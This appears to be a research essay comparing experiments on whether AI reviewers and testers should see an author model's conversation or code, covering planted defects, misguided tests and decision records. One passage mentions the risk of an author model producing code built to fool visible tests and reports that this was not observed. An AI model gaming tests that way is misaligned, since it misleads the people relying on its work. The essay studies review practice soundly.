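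The Sonnet reviewer that had only the specification raised the question about letters in four of five runs and the question about empty keys in three. The two-phase Sonnet reviewer raised the first question in three runs and the second in five. The author and the Sonnet reviewer that had the code from the start read the same specification but raised neither question in any run. A likely reason is that a program has to do something with an empty key, so someone who has written or read the code already has an answer and may not notice that the specification lacks one.

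This is good evidence for making the reviewer write down its reading of the specification before it opens the code, although it comes from only five runs on one service. Starting from the specification was not enough for GPT-5.5, which worked in the same two phases and never raised either question. No reviewer asked about administrators, the open question in the paper's sample contract. We can also learn little from this result about the effect of seeing the author's conversation, because the reviewer that had the code from the start had never seen that conversation and still missed the questions.

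### Where the extra detections came from

Sion and April conclude that independence of context made the evidence stronger. They observed that a fresh session of the author's model, told to test the program, caught faults that the author's tests missed. This observation does not establish that ignorance of the history was the reason.

Sion and April's results do not test the main argument for withholding. In all 15 runs the author's final program passed every hidden test, so they saw no sign of a program built to fool the visible tests or of a misreading shared by code and tests. The only failure they saw was that the author tested too little. Since the author apparently had not misread the specification, a reviewer who read its reasoning could not have picked up a misreading from it. The reasoning might still have narrowed the reviewer's attention to the cases the author had discussed, but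 the experiment did not test that either. Sion and April acknowledge much of this, and suggest that a strong author and precise specifications may have prevented the other two failures.

The gain also rests on few faults. On the loans service, the author and all three Sonnet reviewers caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. Across the two services written by outside models, the two-phase reviewer did better than the author on seven faults and worse on none, which is reassuring, but all seven were in room booking. The rest of the advantage comes from the service that Sion and April wrote themselves and revised after an early pilot. On ordinary mutants, the author's tests caught a median of 95.2%, nearly matching the 96.3% for the reviewer with only the specification.

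The author and the two-phase reviewer also differed in effort. The author had to write a program as well as tests, while the reviewer only wrote tests. The reviewer also had two attempts, received surviving mutants that the author never saw, and used about 126,000 tokens in addition to those the author had used. Extra effort can make a large difference. When Egashira and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-5.6 Sol from low to very high, the share of mutants its tests caught rose from 31.3% to 46.5%, even though it had access to the same information.

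I doubt that effort explains everything. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 extra tokens and did no better than the author, though it is a different model and providers count tokens differently. In Song's experiment, a second review in the original session scored lowest of all ten arrangements. In the rescored results, the Sonnet reviewer with only the specification caught 216 of 230 possible faults, counting each run separately. The author caught 196 and the two-phase reviewer caught 221, so the specification-only reviewer got most of the gain without mutants or a second phase, using a little over half the tokens.

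Two other experiments provide weaker evidence for withholding the development history than they seem to. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, held the number of tests constant and varied what the tester could read. Testers with the detailed rules caught all 30 buggy programs, while those with only a short task description and an instruction to cover edge cases caught 18. This result is a strong reason to give a reviewer the specification, but it cannot explain why the reviewer in Sion and April's experiment did better than the author, who also had the specification.

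Hamdi and colleagues separated a coding agent from a testing agent, which had its own conversation and could run the program but not read its source. The chance that three attempts in a row would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 77.1% when Claude Opus 5 checked its own work. However, the separated agents were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the change of models may explain some of the difference.

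A clean context also doesn't guarantee thorough tests. The agents in *TestSuiteBench* wrote their tests from the specification alone, and even the best missed nearly half the mutants. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made those mutants hard to detect, so that most fail only one reference test, and their typical specification runs to more than 5,000 words. Sion and April's services had ten requirements each, so I would not expect a detection rate above 90% to carry over to a large application.

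To isolate the effect of the history, someone would have to run two fresh sessions of the same model with the same specification, code, mutants and token budget, and give only one of them the author's conversation. A smaller experiment would give the author another 126,000 tokens and tell it to extend its own tests. Sion and April ran neither comparison, so their ten-point gain measures the combined effect of the fresh session and the additional work.

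## The case for showing the reviewer what was agreed

A developer planning a chat program tells the model that a pending command should expire after 60 seconds. The model then writes a design document with a five-minute timeout. A reviewer who has only the document can read it closely, explain exactly when a command expires, and still approve the design. Five minutes is a plausible timeout and nothing else in the document contradicts it, so the only evidence of the mistake is in the conversation.

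Farrag planted this error in a real design document to show what a reviewer can miss without seeing the conversation. A biased reviewer might still notice a broken agreement, but one who has never seen the agreement has nothing to compare the design with. Sion and April's reviewers were in a better position because they received ten written requirements for each service. Design review comes earlier, when people are still settling what the system should do. They now settle much of this in conversation with a model, and the design document may be the first place anyone writes the decisions down.

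### The elephant and the goldfish

Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model is a workflow that withholds the conversation from its reviewers. Dave Rensin, one of its makers, described it in an April essay, *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026). In October the team released a plugin that automates it. Thousands of Google employees use it every day, according to Google's *Introducing the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin* (2026).

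The "elephant" is a long session in which a developer and a model debate the options and write a design document, but no code. Each "goldfish" is a new session with no memory of that discussion. The review has three main checks:

1. A goldfish reads the document and explains the design back to the elephant. If it can't, the document is too ambiguous.
2. Several goldfish play hostile reviewers and look for edge cases, hidden dependencies and gaps in the logic. Their criticism goes back to the elephant.
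3. A last goldfish decides whether the document contains everything needed to write the code, down to file paths and function signatures.

The workflow mainly tests whether the document makes sense on its own. Whoever builds the system may never see the conversation, so a reviewer who has seen it is a poor test reader. Google's *Elephant-Goldfish Model*, the plugin's website, illustrates this with a plan for a student study space that includes the sentence "We keep the Friday rule". The drafting assistant knows the rule, but a fresh reviewer has to ask what it is, as would a new volunteer at the desk. A reviewer who had read the conversation might fill in the rule from memory and never notice that the plan omits it.

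The makers also give a reason closer to Sion and April's, that goldfish share no "blind spots" with the designer. This is doubtful when the same model is both designer and goldfish, since it has the same training even in a new session without the earlier conversation.

The Friday rule is an easy case because the plan mentions it. The same plan says the space opens on 3 March. If the organisers had agreed on 3 May, a goldfish would have had no reason to object. The site tells authors to write down the decisions a reviewer needs, which would solve the problem if authors always recorded them correctly. The workflow has one other chance to catch a wrong date or timeout, when the goldfish explains the design back to the elephant. The elephant has the original agreement, but it also wrote the error and has already missed it once.

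### An experiment with 47 designs

Farrag measured how much reviewers lose without the conversation. The experiment used 47 public software design documents from 31 repositories. A model planted nine defects in each document, three of each of these kinds:

- **Omitted decisions.** The chat design still requires event logging but no longer mentions the agreement to turn off disk writes during tests.
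- **Conflicts with agreements.** The timeout is five minutes instead of 60 seconds.
- **Defects visible in the document.** The design claims that the program emits ten events and lists twelve.

For each document, a separate session wrote both sides of a drafting conversation of about 2,000 words. Each omitted decision and each violated requirement appeared once in the conversation. It also contained seven or eight other agreements that the document was consistent with, so a reviewer could not simply report every agreement as broken.

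Two reviewers used the same Opus model in fresh sessions, with the same request, which named the kinds of defect to look for. One received only the document, while the other also received the conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange. Each reviewed every document three times, which gave it 423 chances to catch each kind of defect. Farrag also ran Google's plugin on each document, once with Opus and once with another model, MiMo, and later repeated the document-only review with a general request that did not list the defects.

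| Reviewer | Omitted decisions | Conflicts with agreements | Visible defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, document and conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| Opus, document only | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Opus, document only, general request | 62.9% | 0.2% | 84.4% |
| Google's plugin with Opus, document only | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |
| Google's plugin with MiMo, document only | 54.6% | 4.3% | 83.0% |

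The huge gap on conflicts was built into the experiment's design. Before the experiment, Farrag tried the candidate conflicts on reviewers who had only the document, and discarded any that they flagged. The 0.2% detection rate, one in 423 chances, therefore confirms that the filter worked. It doesn't measure how many real broken agreements such reviewers would miss, and some would look odd to anyone, such as a timeout of five years. The 98.3% detection rate is more informative, because a reviewer who had the conversation could have overlooked one sentence in 2,000 words but rarely did.

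Farrag applied no such filter to the omitted decisions, so 62.4%, a respectable figure, is a fairer measure of what a fresh reader can do. Someone who reads that a program logs events may well ask how the tests avoid writing to disk, without knowing that anybody discussed it. But other omissions leave no clue in the document. The document-only reviewer found 79 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three runs and 43 in none.

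Repeating the document-only review finds few of these hidden omissions. Farrag took the 140 cases that the document-only reviewer had missed in two runs and found that it caught 11 of them in its remaining run. The reviewer with the conversation caught 121 of them. Across all the documents, having the conversation helped the reviewer catch about one more omitted decision per design. It helped on 36 documents, made no difference on ten and hurt on one.

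### Checking the judges

Models also decided whether a reviewer's finding matched a planted defect. Farrag used three judges from different model families and tested them by mixing in six sham defects per document, which described faults nobody had planted. As a further check, a fourth model wrote findings that did describe the planted defects. The judges recognised 3,362 of 3,384 and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 shams. Under an earlier version of their instructions, they had credited too many shams to the plugin's reports on the first 12 documents, so Farrag tightened the wording before they judged the other 35.

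These error rates allow a correction. Suppose a reviewer truly reports a share *r* of the defects, the judges recognise a share *s* of correct findings, and they credit a share *f* of defects that the reviewer did not report. The observed recall *p* is then

$$p = s\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

With *s* at 99% and *f* at 1%, for example, an observed 62.4% becomes 62.7%. Farrag estimated the rates separately for each reviewer and kind of defect. After correction, the conversation's advantage on omitted decisions was 32.6 percentage points, with a 98.33% confidence interval from 23.6 to 41.4. The correction assumes that judges are as accurate on reviewers' own findings as on the specially written ones. Farrag had no independent human labels to check this, but a gap this large could remain even if the judges made many errors.

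### What the history cost

The results for visible defects matter most for the dispute over withholding the conversation. If reading the conversation makes a reviewer lenient, a reviewer who has it should miss more contradictions and wrong facts in the document itself. The reviewer with the conversation caught 370 of 423 visible defects, and the reviewer without it caught 374. After correction, the difference was 0.6 points. Farrag's equivalence tests gave a plausible range from 2.9 points in favour of the conversation to 4.5 points against it. Farrag had set a generous equivalence margin of 15 points in advance, but the result would also meet a much stricter one.

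On these designs, the history added a lot of evidence and distracted the reviewer very little. Results changed little when Farrag lengthened the conversation to about 10,000 words for 15 documents. The reviewer still caught 124 of 135 omitted decisions and 121 of 135 visible defects. Real sessions can be several times longer, and Song reports that they routinely exceed 50,000 tokens.

The plugin's extra stages didn't make up for the missing conversation. With Opus, it caught 44.9% of all the planted defects, compared with 50.4% for a single document-only review, and took about nine minutes instead of two. Pooling three single reviews raised recall to 54.4% and took less time than the plugin, although a developer would have to read about 69 findings, including duplicates. The plugin did find nine omitted decisions that all three single reviews missed.

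This test is slightly unfair to Google's workflow. Farrag ran the reviews unattended, without the code that the plugin can give its reviewers or a developer or elephant session to respond to the findings. Recall also doesn't measure the quality of the goldfish's summary of the design, which is much of what the makers want from the first check.

### How far the result carries

Farrag's conversations were much cleaner than real ones because each agreement was explicit and never reversed. In a real session the developer might ask for 60 seconds, change it to two minutes an hour later, and settle on five after seeing a test fail. A reviewer who found only the first message would reject a correct design.

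The conversations also contained the right answers, whereas Sion and April worry about a history that contains the author's misreading, such as the remark in the payment example that each customer has a single session. Farrag did not write the conversations to defend the planted errors, so the visible-defect result is good evidence that reading true agreements does not make a reviewer worse at finding defects, but much weaker evidence about the effect of reading a persuasive wrong argument. The reviewer had not written the design, although its prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own, so the experiment does not test an author reviewing its own work.

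Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. Farrag also tested 11 documents containing a real error that someone later corrected. The reviewer with a conversation caught three of these errors, the document-only reviewer caught four, and the two versions of the plugin caught three and five. The conversations were based only on the documents, so they contained no evidence missing from them. With one review per arrangement, the small differences mean nothing, but the overall rate is far below the nearly 90% for visible planted defects.

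The experiment also did not test a reviewer given the document and a list of requirements but not the conversation, which is the test that matters most for specification-only review. Farrag's document-only reviewer had no separate statement of the requirements, so it was doing artifact-only review. A list containing "pending commands expire after 60 seconds" would have given it the decisive fact without any of the conversation. Farrag's results strongly support giving the reviewer the agreements, but they don't show whether it also needs the rest of the history.

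There is some evidence that showing a reviewer even the requirements can make its review less accurate. In Song's first experiment, a fresh reviewer with the original prompt had an F1 of 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for one with only the artifact. But most of the difference came from one of the three runs. In the last run the reviewer with the prompt scored higher, and the averaged difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). In a later experiment with other models, withholding the requirements raised F1 by two to three points for two weaker reviewers and lowered it by 0.2 points for the strongest, but Song did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

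A reader could judge most of Song's planted errors, such as false facts and contradictions, without knowing the request, so seeing the prompt could not help much. The exception is missing functionality, where the reviewer with the prompt should have had an advantage. It caught 13% of those errors, while the artifact-only reviewer caught 19%. Perhaps a request directs attention to what it mentions. This result is a reason to keep a separate reading without the request, but the difference is too small and unsteady to justify never showing the reviewer what the customer wanted.

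### What human reviewers ask for

Human reviewers mostly complain of having too little context. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Understanding the change was the difficulty that came up most clearly in the interviews. One tester most needed to know what had prompted the change.

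The programmers rated finding defects as requiring more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of those surveyed, 91% took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% thought that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle faults. Reviewers went to talk to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this low share largely to reviewers' poor understanding of what they were reading.

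The study covered what reviewers felt they needed and did not measure how many defects they missed. A conversation with the author can inform or mislead a reviewer, and a misled reviewer will still report feeling better informed. Some of the developers distrusted authors' descriptions because people say they are changing one thing while changing several. Reviewers also usually become familiar with files by working on them, which they can do without hearing the author defend the latest change. The study therefore supports telling reviewers why a change exists and giving them the surrounding code, but it provides less support for handing over everything the author said while making the change.

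### Decisions without the arguments

Farrag suggests a possible compromise in which the reviewer reads a short record of the decisions instead of the conversation. Software teams already use architecture decision records for this. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes each one as a short document giving a decision, its context, its consequences and its status (proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded). Teams keep superseded records instead of deleting them. An accepted record that pending commands expire after 60 seconds would be enough to expose the chat design's timeout.

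In the context section of the usual format, the author explains why the decision was right, so the reviewer would have to receive the record without that section to be protected from the author's views. A harder problem is that authors make decisions too. In the payment example, the author could record "retry keys belong to the login session" as an accepted decision. A reviewer would then see that the code matches the record and approve the double charge, with more confidence than without a record.

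The record has to separate what the product owner agreed to from what the author chose. *Record Sufficiency* points out that existing formats have no place for the authority or rule that settled a matter. For this purpose, an entry might need only the decision, who agreed to it and whether it still applies. The record would include, as a fact about the environment, the product owner's remark that the app logs customers out whenever the connection drops. It would omit the author's belief that each customer has one session, unless the owner had confirmed it.

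Models seem able to use decision records when checking code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had models check code against 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects. The best models were more than 90% accurate on a sample that human experts also checked. The models did well when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, and worse when it depended on how a team had deployed the software or on knowledge within the organisation. They had only 8 to 15 billion parameters, so current models would probably do better. But Su and colleagues included the context and consequences with each decision, so we can't tell from their results how well models would do with records that leave out the reasons.

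Producing the record may be harder than using it. If the author writes it, a decision they forgot while drafting the design may be missing from the record too. Another model could instead extract the decisions from the conversation. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) tested this approach on transcripts of five software design meetings. The system drafted a list of decisions, criticised and revised it, and then wrote the records. It captured most of the decisions four senior architects identified. Simpler prompting sometimes led to passing comments being recorded as decisions.

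For an online game, the system also wrote that the network had to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, though nobody in the meeting had said so. Da Silva and Gama traced the figures to an unrelated project's decision record, which the system had retrieved as background. A reviewer who trusted the system's record would reject a good design for a small game. Someone who took part in the conversation therefore needs to check the record before a reviewer relies on it. This is less work than rereading the transcript, but that person still has to remember what the group agreed.

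Records also go out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) says that open-source projects rarely have decision records and rarely update their architecture documentation. *Lore* (2026) adds that decision records usually cover large choices, such as which database to use, and leave out smaller ones, such as how a module retries a failed request. Ana's double charge came from one of these smaller choices. *Lore* proposes storing such decisions in the message that accompanies each code change, so that they stay attached to the code they explain. This would help later reviewers find them, but the code's author would usually write the message, based on their own understanding of what the customer wanted.

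Nobody has compared a reviewer given a decision record with one given the full conversation. Farrag's conversations were already close to decision records, since they stated each of some fourteen agreements once, in plain terms. This may be why they helped so much and did so little harm. A fair test would use real drafting sessions, with their reversals and bad arguments, and give one reviewer the transcript and another only the agreements still in force.

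Until someone runs that test, a team can do both kinds of reading. Farrag recommends a cold reading to find out what a reader can learn from the document alone, and a check against recorded decisions to find out whether the document matches them. Doing the cold reading first prevents the reviewer from using the record to fill gaps that a new reader should notice. Farrag also proposes labelling each finding with the evidence needed to verify it, such as two passages in the design or a decision in the conversation. For the chat program, the developer would then see the five-minute timeout beside the request for 60 seconds and could say which was still right.

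## Whether seeing the code weakens the tests

A reviewer who never reads the author's conversation can still pick up the author's misreading from the code. In the payment example, the line that stores retry keys by login session contains the same mistake as the remark that each customer has a single session. Code-blind testing prevents this, but the tester also loses any clues in the code about where to look for faults.

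### Two experiments from the 1980s

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for 34 faults in four small programs, using three techniques. In functional testing, which is code-blind, the tester works out test cases from the specification, runs them, and compares the program's behaviour with what the specification requires. In structural testing, the tester reads the source code and devises tests until every statement has run at least once. In code reading, which involves no tests, the reader works out what each small part of the program does, combines the parts into a description of the whole, and compares that description with the specification.

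The professionals found the most faults, and found them fastest, by reading the code. They found more faults with functional testing than with structural testing. One group of students did equally well with code reading and functional testing and worse with structural testing, while the other group did about equally well with all three. Functional testers were the worst at estimating what share of the faults they had found, perhaps because they could not see which parts of the program their tests had missed.

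For these people, the specification was a better source of tests than the program's statements. But careful reading of the code worked at least as well as testing without seeing it, so this result is not a reason to hide the code. The programs contained no comments, so the readers had no explanations from the author.

Cleanroom, a method from IBM's Federal Systems Division, restricts the developers instead. They may not run their own programs, and must convince themselves by reading and formal argument that the code is right. Independent testers then run the program on random inputs, chosen to match how often real users perform each operation. In *Cleanroom software development*, Selby, Basili and Baker (1986) had fifteen three-student teams write the same electronic mail system. Ten teams used Cleanroom, and the other five could run and debug their code. The Cleanroom teams met the requirements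 more completely and passed a higher share of the final tests. All ten made every delivery they had scheduled, compared with two of the other five.

In this experiment, the same independent tester tested both groups' programs, using a profile of how people used an existing mail system. The groups differed in whether the programmers could run their own code. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about programmers who debug until the tests pass, but none about testers who read the code, even though it is sometimes taken as support for code-blind testing.

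### How a faulty program misleads its tester

A test needs an input and an expected output. The input can come from anywhere, but the expected output has to come from some account of what the program should do. A model given a two-sentence task description and forty lines of code has two such accounts. It may have to interpret the description, but it can trace the code to get an exact answer for any input. If the code is wrong, that answer is wrong too, and the resulting test passes on the faulty program and would fail on a repaired one.

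In the payment example, such a tester might choose the scenario that exposes the fault but still approve the double charge because they expect two transactions.

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how much this matters. They had five models (two small GPT models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) write ten programs for each task in three public collections of Python problems. They kept only programs that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected only if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

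A model caught about 14% of the faults when it wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, and about 25% when it wrote them in a fresh session with only the task description. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Konstantinou and colleagues also gave the description and the faulty program to a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. This tester did 13.2 points worse on average than one with the description alone, which is roughly what models lost by staying in the original conversation. For these models, a fresh session helped only if it also hid the code. The original conversation contained little besides a request and a program, so the experiment did not test the effect of long transcripts full of reasoning and failed attempts. But the result suggests that withholding the conversation while sharing the code may still expose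 the tester to the author's misreading.

Giving testers the task description as well as the code improved their results by only 1.9 points over the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried having the model summarise the code first, reason step by step about what to test, or question and correct its own tests, but none of these remedies worked. With self-questioning, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

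On one of the three collections, they also weakened the descriptions by removing detail, using vaguer words or altering the formatting. Testers who had only a weakened description still did 10.6 to 14.0 points better than testers who had the original description and the incorrect code.

Every program in this experiment was faulty, so the results don't show how often code-blind tests would reject correct work, or whether reading the code helps when the code is right. The better arrangement also missed three out of four faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had selected the hard ones.

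### Real bugs in Java projects

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used bugs that people had made and later fixed. (They are a different team from the one behind *SpecBench*.) They took 318 methods from 17 open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version, and had eleven models write tests. Running each test on both versions sorts the tests into four kinds:

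| On the buggy version | On the fixed version | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Catches the bug ("effective") |
| Passes | Fails | Approves the bug ("misguided") |
| Passes | Passes | Does not expose the bug |
| Fails | Fails | Expects something neither version does |

One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should report them as equal if their characters match. Java can store text in several types of object, and the buggy version wrongly reported a difference when the types differed. A model that saw this version wrote a test expecting "abc" in one type to be unequal to "abc" in another.

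When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided, meaning they treated the bug as correct behavior, and 2.98% were effective, meaning they caught it. When the models were given the fixed code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% were effective. Nobody has the fixed version in practice, but the comparison isolates the bug's influence well because the rest of the procedure was the same. The percentages are small because most tests never reach the bug. More than 90% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed one.

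Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in the probabilities that models assign to tests. They scored each test *T*, given code *C*, by the average log probability of its tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time):

$$S(T,C) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \log P(t_i \mid C, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

When DeepSeek-V3 scored the tests, misguided tests had an average log-probability per token of −1.21 beside the buggy code and −1.31 beside the fixed code. That difference of 0.10 makes each token about 11% more probable beside the buggy code, and a 50-token test about 150 times more probable. Effective tests were less probable beside the buggy code, averaging −1.30 there and −1.23 beside the fixed code. Two other scoring models showed the same pattern.

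In this study, stronger models seemed more likely to write misguided tests when shown buggy code. The models that wrote the largest share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the largest share of misguided tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.72). A model that traces code accurately will also reproduce a bug accurately. The correlation rests on 13 model settings and on models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence about what the strongest models do now.

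### Replacing the code with a description

The Java methods had no separate specifications, so Zhao and colleagues had each model write one. The model read the buggy method and described what it was probably meant to do. A test writer then received the description, the method's name and inputs, and the surrounding class. In a more demanding version, the model first looked for errors and omissions, then described a corrected method. The table gives averages across the models. Its last column shows for how many of the 318 methods at least one test caught the bug.

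| What the test writer had | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Buggy code and an instruction to look for errors first | 3.85% | 3.06% | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Description of a corrected method only | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |

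Replacing the code with a description increased the number of effective tests by about 83 per model. Adding the same description while leaving the code in view increased it by only about 18. An explicit warning that the code might be wrong did little better. The same search for errors helped much more when its result went to a test writer who couldn't see the code.

Test writers who worked only from names and context, with neither code nor description, caught bugs in ten more methods than those who had the code. But they were guessing a great deal, and only 57% of their tests passed on either version, compared with 81% for test writers with a description. Hiding the code helped, but most of the improvement came from providing the description.

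The gap widened when Zhao and colleagues gave the models three rounds to repair tests that failed to run. Models given a description gained about 36 effective tests and 18 misguided ones, while those given the buggy code gained about 18 effective and 32 misguided. A coding agent that keeps revising its tests while looking at a faulty program may therefore become steadily more confident that the faulty behavior is correct.

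In this study, hiding the code raised the share of methods whose bugs were detected from 14% to 23%, or to 27% with the more demanding description. Konstantinou and colleagues found a rise from 14% to 25%. The close match is partly luck, because both sets of figures depend on how hard the chosen bugs were. Still, it is reassuring that two teams found a similar gap in different languages, one using bugs made by models and the other using bugs made by people.

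The descriptions are an imperfect substitute for a specification because a model derived them from the buggy code, and some repeated the bug. A customer's statement of the requirements would not have this problem and might help more.

### When the rules are explicit

Some of the testers in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments had such a statement, and in the main experiments none of them saw the code. Models had written the 30 faulty programs from short task descriptions, and the faults were mostly missing checks that the descriptions did not mention. For example, a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit should report an error if the lower limit exceeds the upper one, but the models usually left out this check.

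Testers who got the full rules as a plain paragraph caught 27 of the 30 faulty programs. Testers who got only the short description caught two, even though they were told to break the task into separate behaviours and test each one. Splitting the rules into a list and asking for one test per rule raised the count to 30, because it covered a rule for dividing money into equal shares that a tester working from the paragraph had missed.

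The earlier result, in which a tester told to cover edge cases caught only 18 of the 30, did not hold when Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test through another company's service. There, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught all 30 without the rules, so having the rules no longer improved its detection. The rules still helped most of the other testers they tried.

Detailed rules made no difference on algorithmic tasks, where the hard part is the method of calculation. On eight such tasks, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid programs, so testers had nothing to catch. On 24 problems from HumanEval+, one of the collections that Konstantinou and colleagues used, testers with the rules caught 13 of 22 faulty programs and testers without them caught 14. The problem statements already covered the behaviour that mattered.

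The most direct evidence on whether to hide the code comes from a small side experiment in which Haeri and Ghelichi added the code of 24 faulty programs to the testers' instructions. Testers with only the short description caught seven of the faulty programs without the code and none with it. Testers with the full rules caught all 24 either way.

The first result agrees with Konstantinou and colleagues, and the second suggests when their finding stops applying. If the specification doesn't cover a case, the tester adopts the code's behaviour as the right answer. If a rule states the right behaviour for exactly that case, and the tester has to write a test for that rule, the code is much less likely to mislead the tester. Both kinds of tester had standing instructions to work out expected values from the specification and not from any code, but the instructions did not protect them when there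 was no relevant rule.

Twenty-four programs from a few tiny tasks are limited evidence, and because the tester caught everything, the experiment could not measure a small loss. Real specifications also have far more than five rules, and a tester that follows a rule it has just read might still defer to the code when the rule is on the fortieth page of the specification. But if the result holds up, hiding the code matters most where the specification lacks detail, which is also where a tester who can't see the code has to guess.

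A tester that has to guess at the requirements may reject correct programs. Haeri and Ghelichi had GPT-5.5 test both the 30 faulty programs and 18 correct ones. With the short description alone, its tests caught 93% of the faulty programs but rejected 56% of the correct ones. If one program in ten were faulty, then out of 100 programs these tests would catch about nine of the ten faulty ones and reject about 50 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one in six rejected programs would actually be faulty. With the rules, GPT-5.5 caught every faulty program and rejected no correct one. A team that hides the code without supplying a detailed specification may soon start to ignore the tester's results.

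### What a tester loses without the code

The code often contains boundaries that are not in the specification. Suppose the payment server keeps only the first 32 characters of each retry key. Two purchases whose keys begin with the same 32 characters would then look like one, and the server would never charge for the second. The specification requires only that a new key be treated as a new purchase. A code-blind tester would probably use two short keys and see nothing wrong, while a tester who had read the code would know to try two long keys that share their first 32 characters.

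Haeri and Ghelichi recorded a real case in which a glance at the code might have shown a tester which value to try. The function divides a list into chunks, and its rules require a chunk size of at least one. The tester tried zero, which the function already rejected, and so missed that it accepted minus one.

Random inputs can make up for some of this. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried a tester that generated many random inputs from the short description and checked general properties, such as whether a list came out sorted. It caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs without seeing the code or the detailed rules. But two of its fifteen sets of checks also rejected the correct program because they treated the Roman numeral IIII as an error. Random inputs would also be unlikely to include two keys that agree for exactly 32 characters.

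There is good evidence that reading the code helps a tester reach faults, and that problems arise when the tester writes the expected output. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026; a different team from Hamdi's, which studied engineering simulations) separated these two steps in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs. It detects the fault only if its expected output also differs from the faulty program's output. On 6,066 faulty programs, test suites that models wrote with access to the code triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average and detected 1% to 2%. For most of the faults they triggered, the models had given the faulty program's output as the expected one.

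Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that triggered faults, hid the code and had a model write new expected outputs from the task description. Detection improved by about 6.6 points on average in the sets of tests they had selected for catching mutants. For GPT-5-mini on one collection, it rose from 1% to 28.6%. Detection did not change in the sets they had selected for running every statement or branch, which is odd because a corrected expected output should help however they chose the input. They say this is because only the expected outputs had changed, which does not explain it. They also chose these inputs using a correct program, which a working tester would not have.

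Konstantinou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their code-blind testers detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. The number of tests and the share of the program's lines they ran did not explain the difference in detection either, so the quality of the expected answers probably did.

Even if code misleads testers only when it is wrong, they can't use that to decide when to read it, because their job is to find out whether it is wrong. If the program is correct, it has no faults to catch, and reading it helps by reducing false rejections and improving protection against later changes. Sion and April mostly measured the second benefit. Their reviewer caught slightly more planted faults with the code than without it, but the program it read was correct in every run. This is compatible with the result from Konstantinou and colleagues, whose testers read only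 faulty code.

Showing the test writer the code may only slightly reduce false rejections. On the fixed Java methods, 39.0% of tests failed when the test writer had a description and 37.5% when it had the code. (Both figures apparently include the roughly one-fifth of tests that did not compile.) But this comparison favors hiding the code, because here the model had derived the description from correct code.

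Sion and April's two phases let the tester read the code after freezing a first set of tests. This protects the first set, but the code can still influence any expected answers written in the second phase. A stricter arrangement would use two sessions. One would read the code and propose inputs, such as two keys that share their first 32 characters. The other would decide from the specification alone what should happen, which in this case is two charges. An unusual input might hint at what the code does, but it would not supply the answer. Where the specification doesn't settle the answer, the second session should say so instead of guessing.

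### An experiment on current models

None of these studies settles what a team should do with the strongest models of 2026. Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models. Zhao and colleagues used models that are more than a year old, and Haeri and Ghelichi used only 24 programs to test the effect of showing the code.

A better experiment would have current models write programs from detailed specifications and keep the correct and faulty ones in their natural proportions. Testers from the same model, with equal token budgets, would work on the same programs in five arrangements. In the first four, testers would get either detailed rules or a short description, with the code either visible or hidden. The fifth would use the two sessions just described, one choosing inputs from the code and the other writing expected outputs from the rules. The experimenters would also run every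 test on a correct reference program, so that they could count triggered faults, detected faults and false rejections separately.

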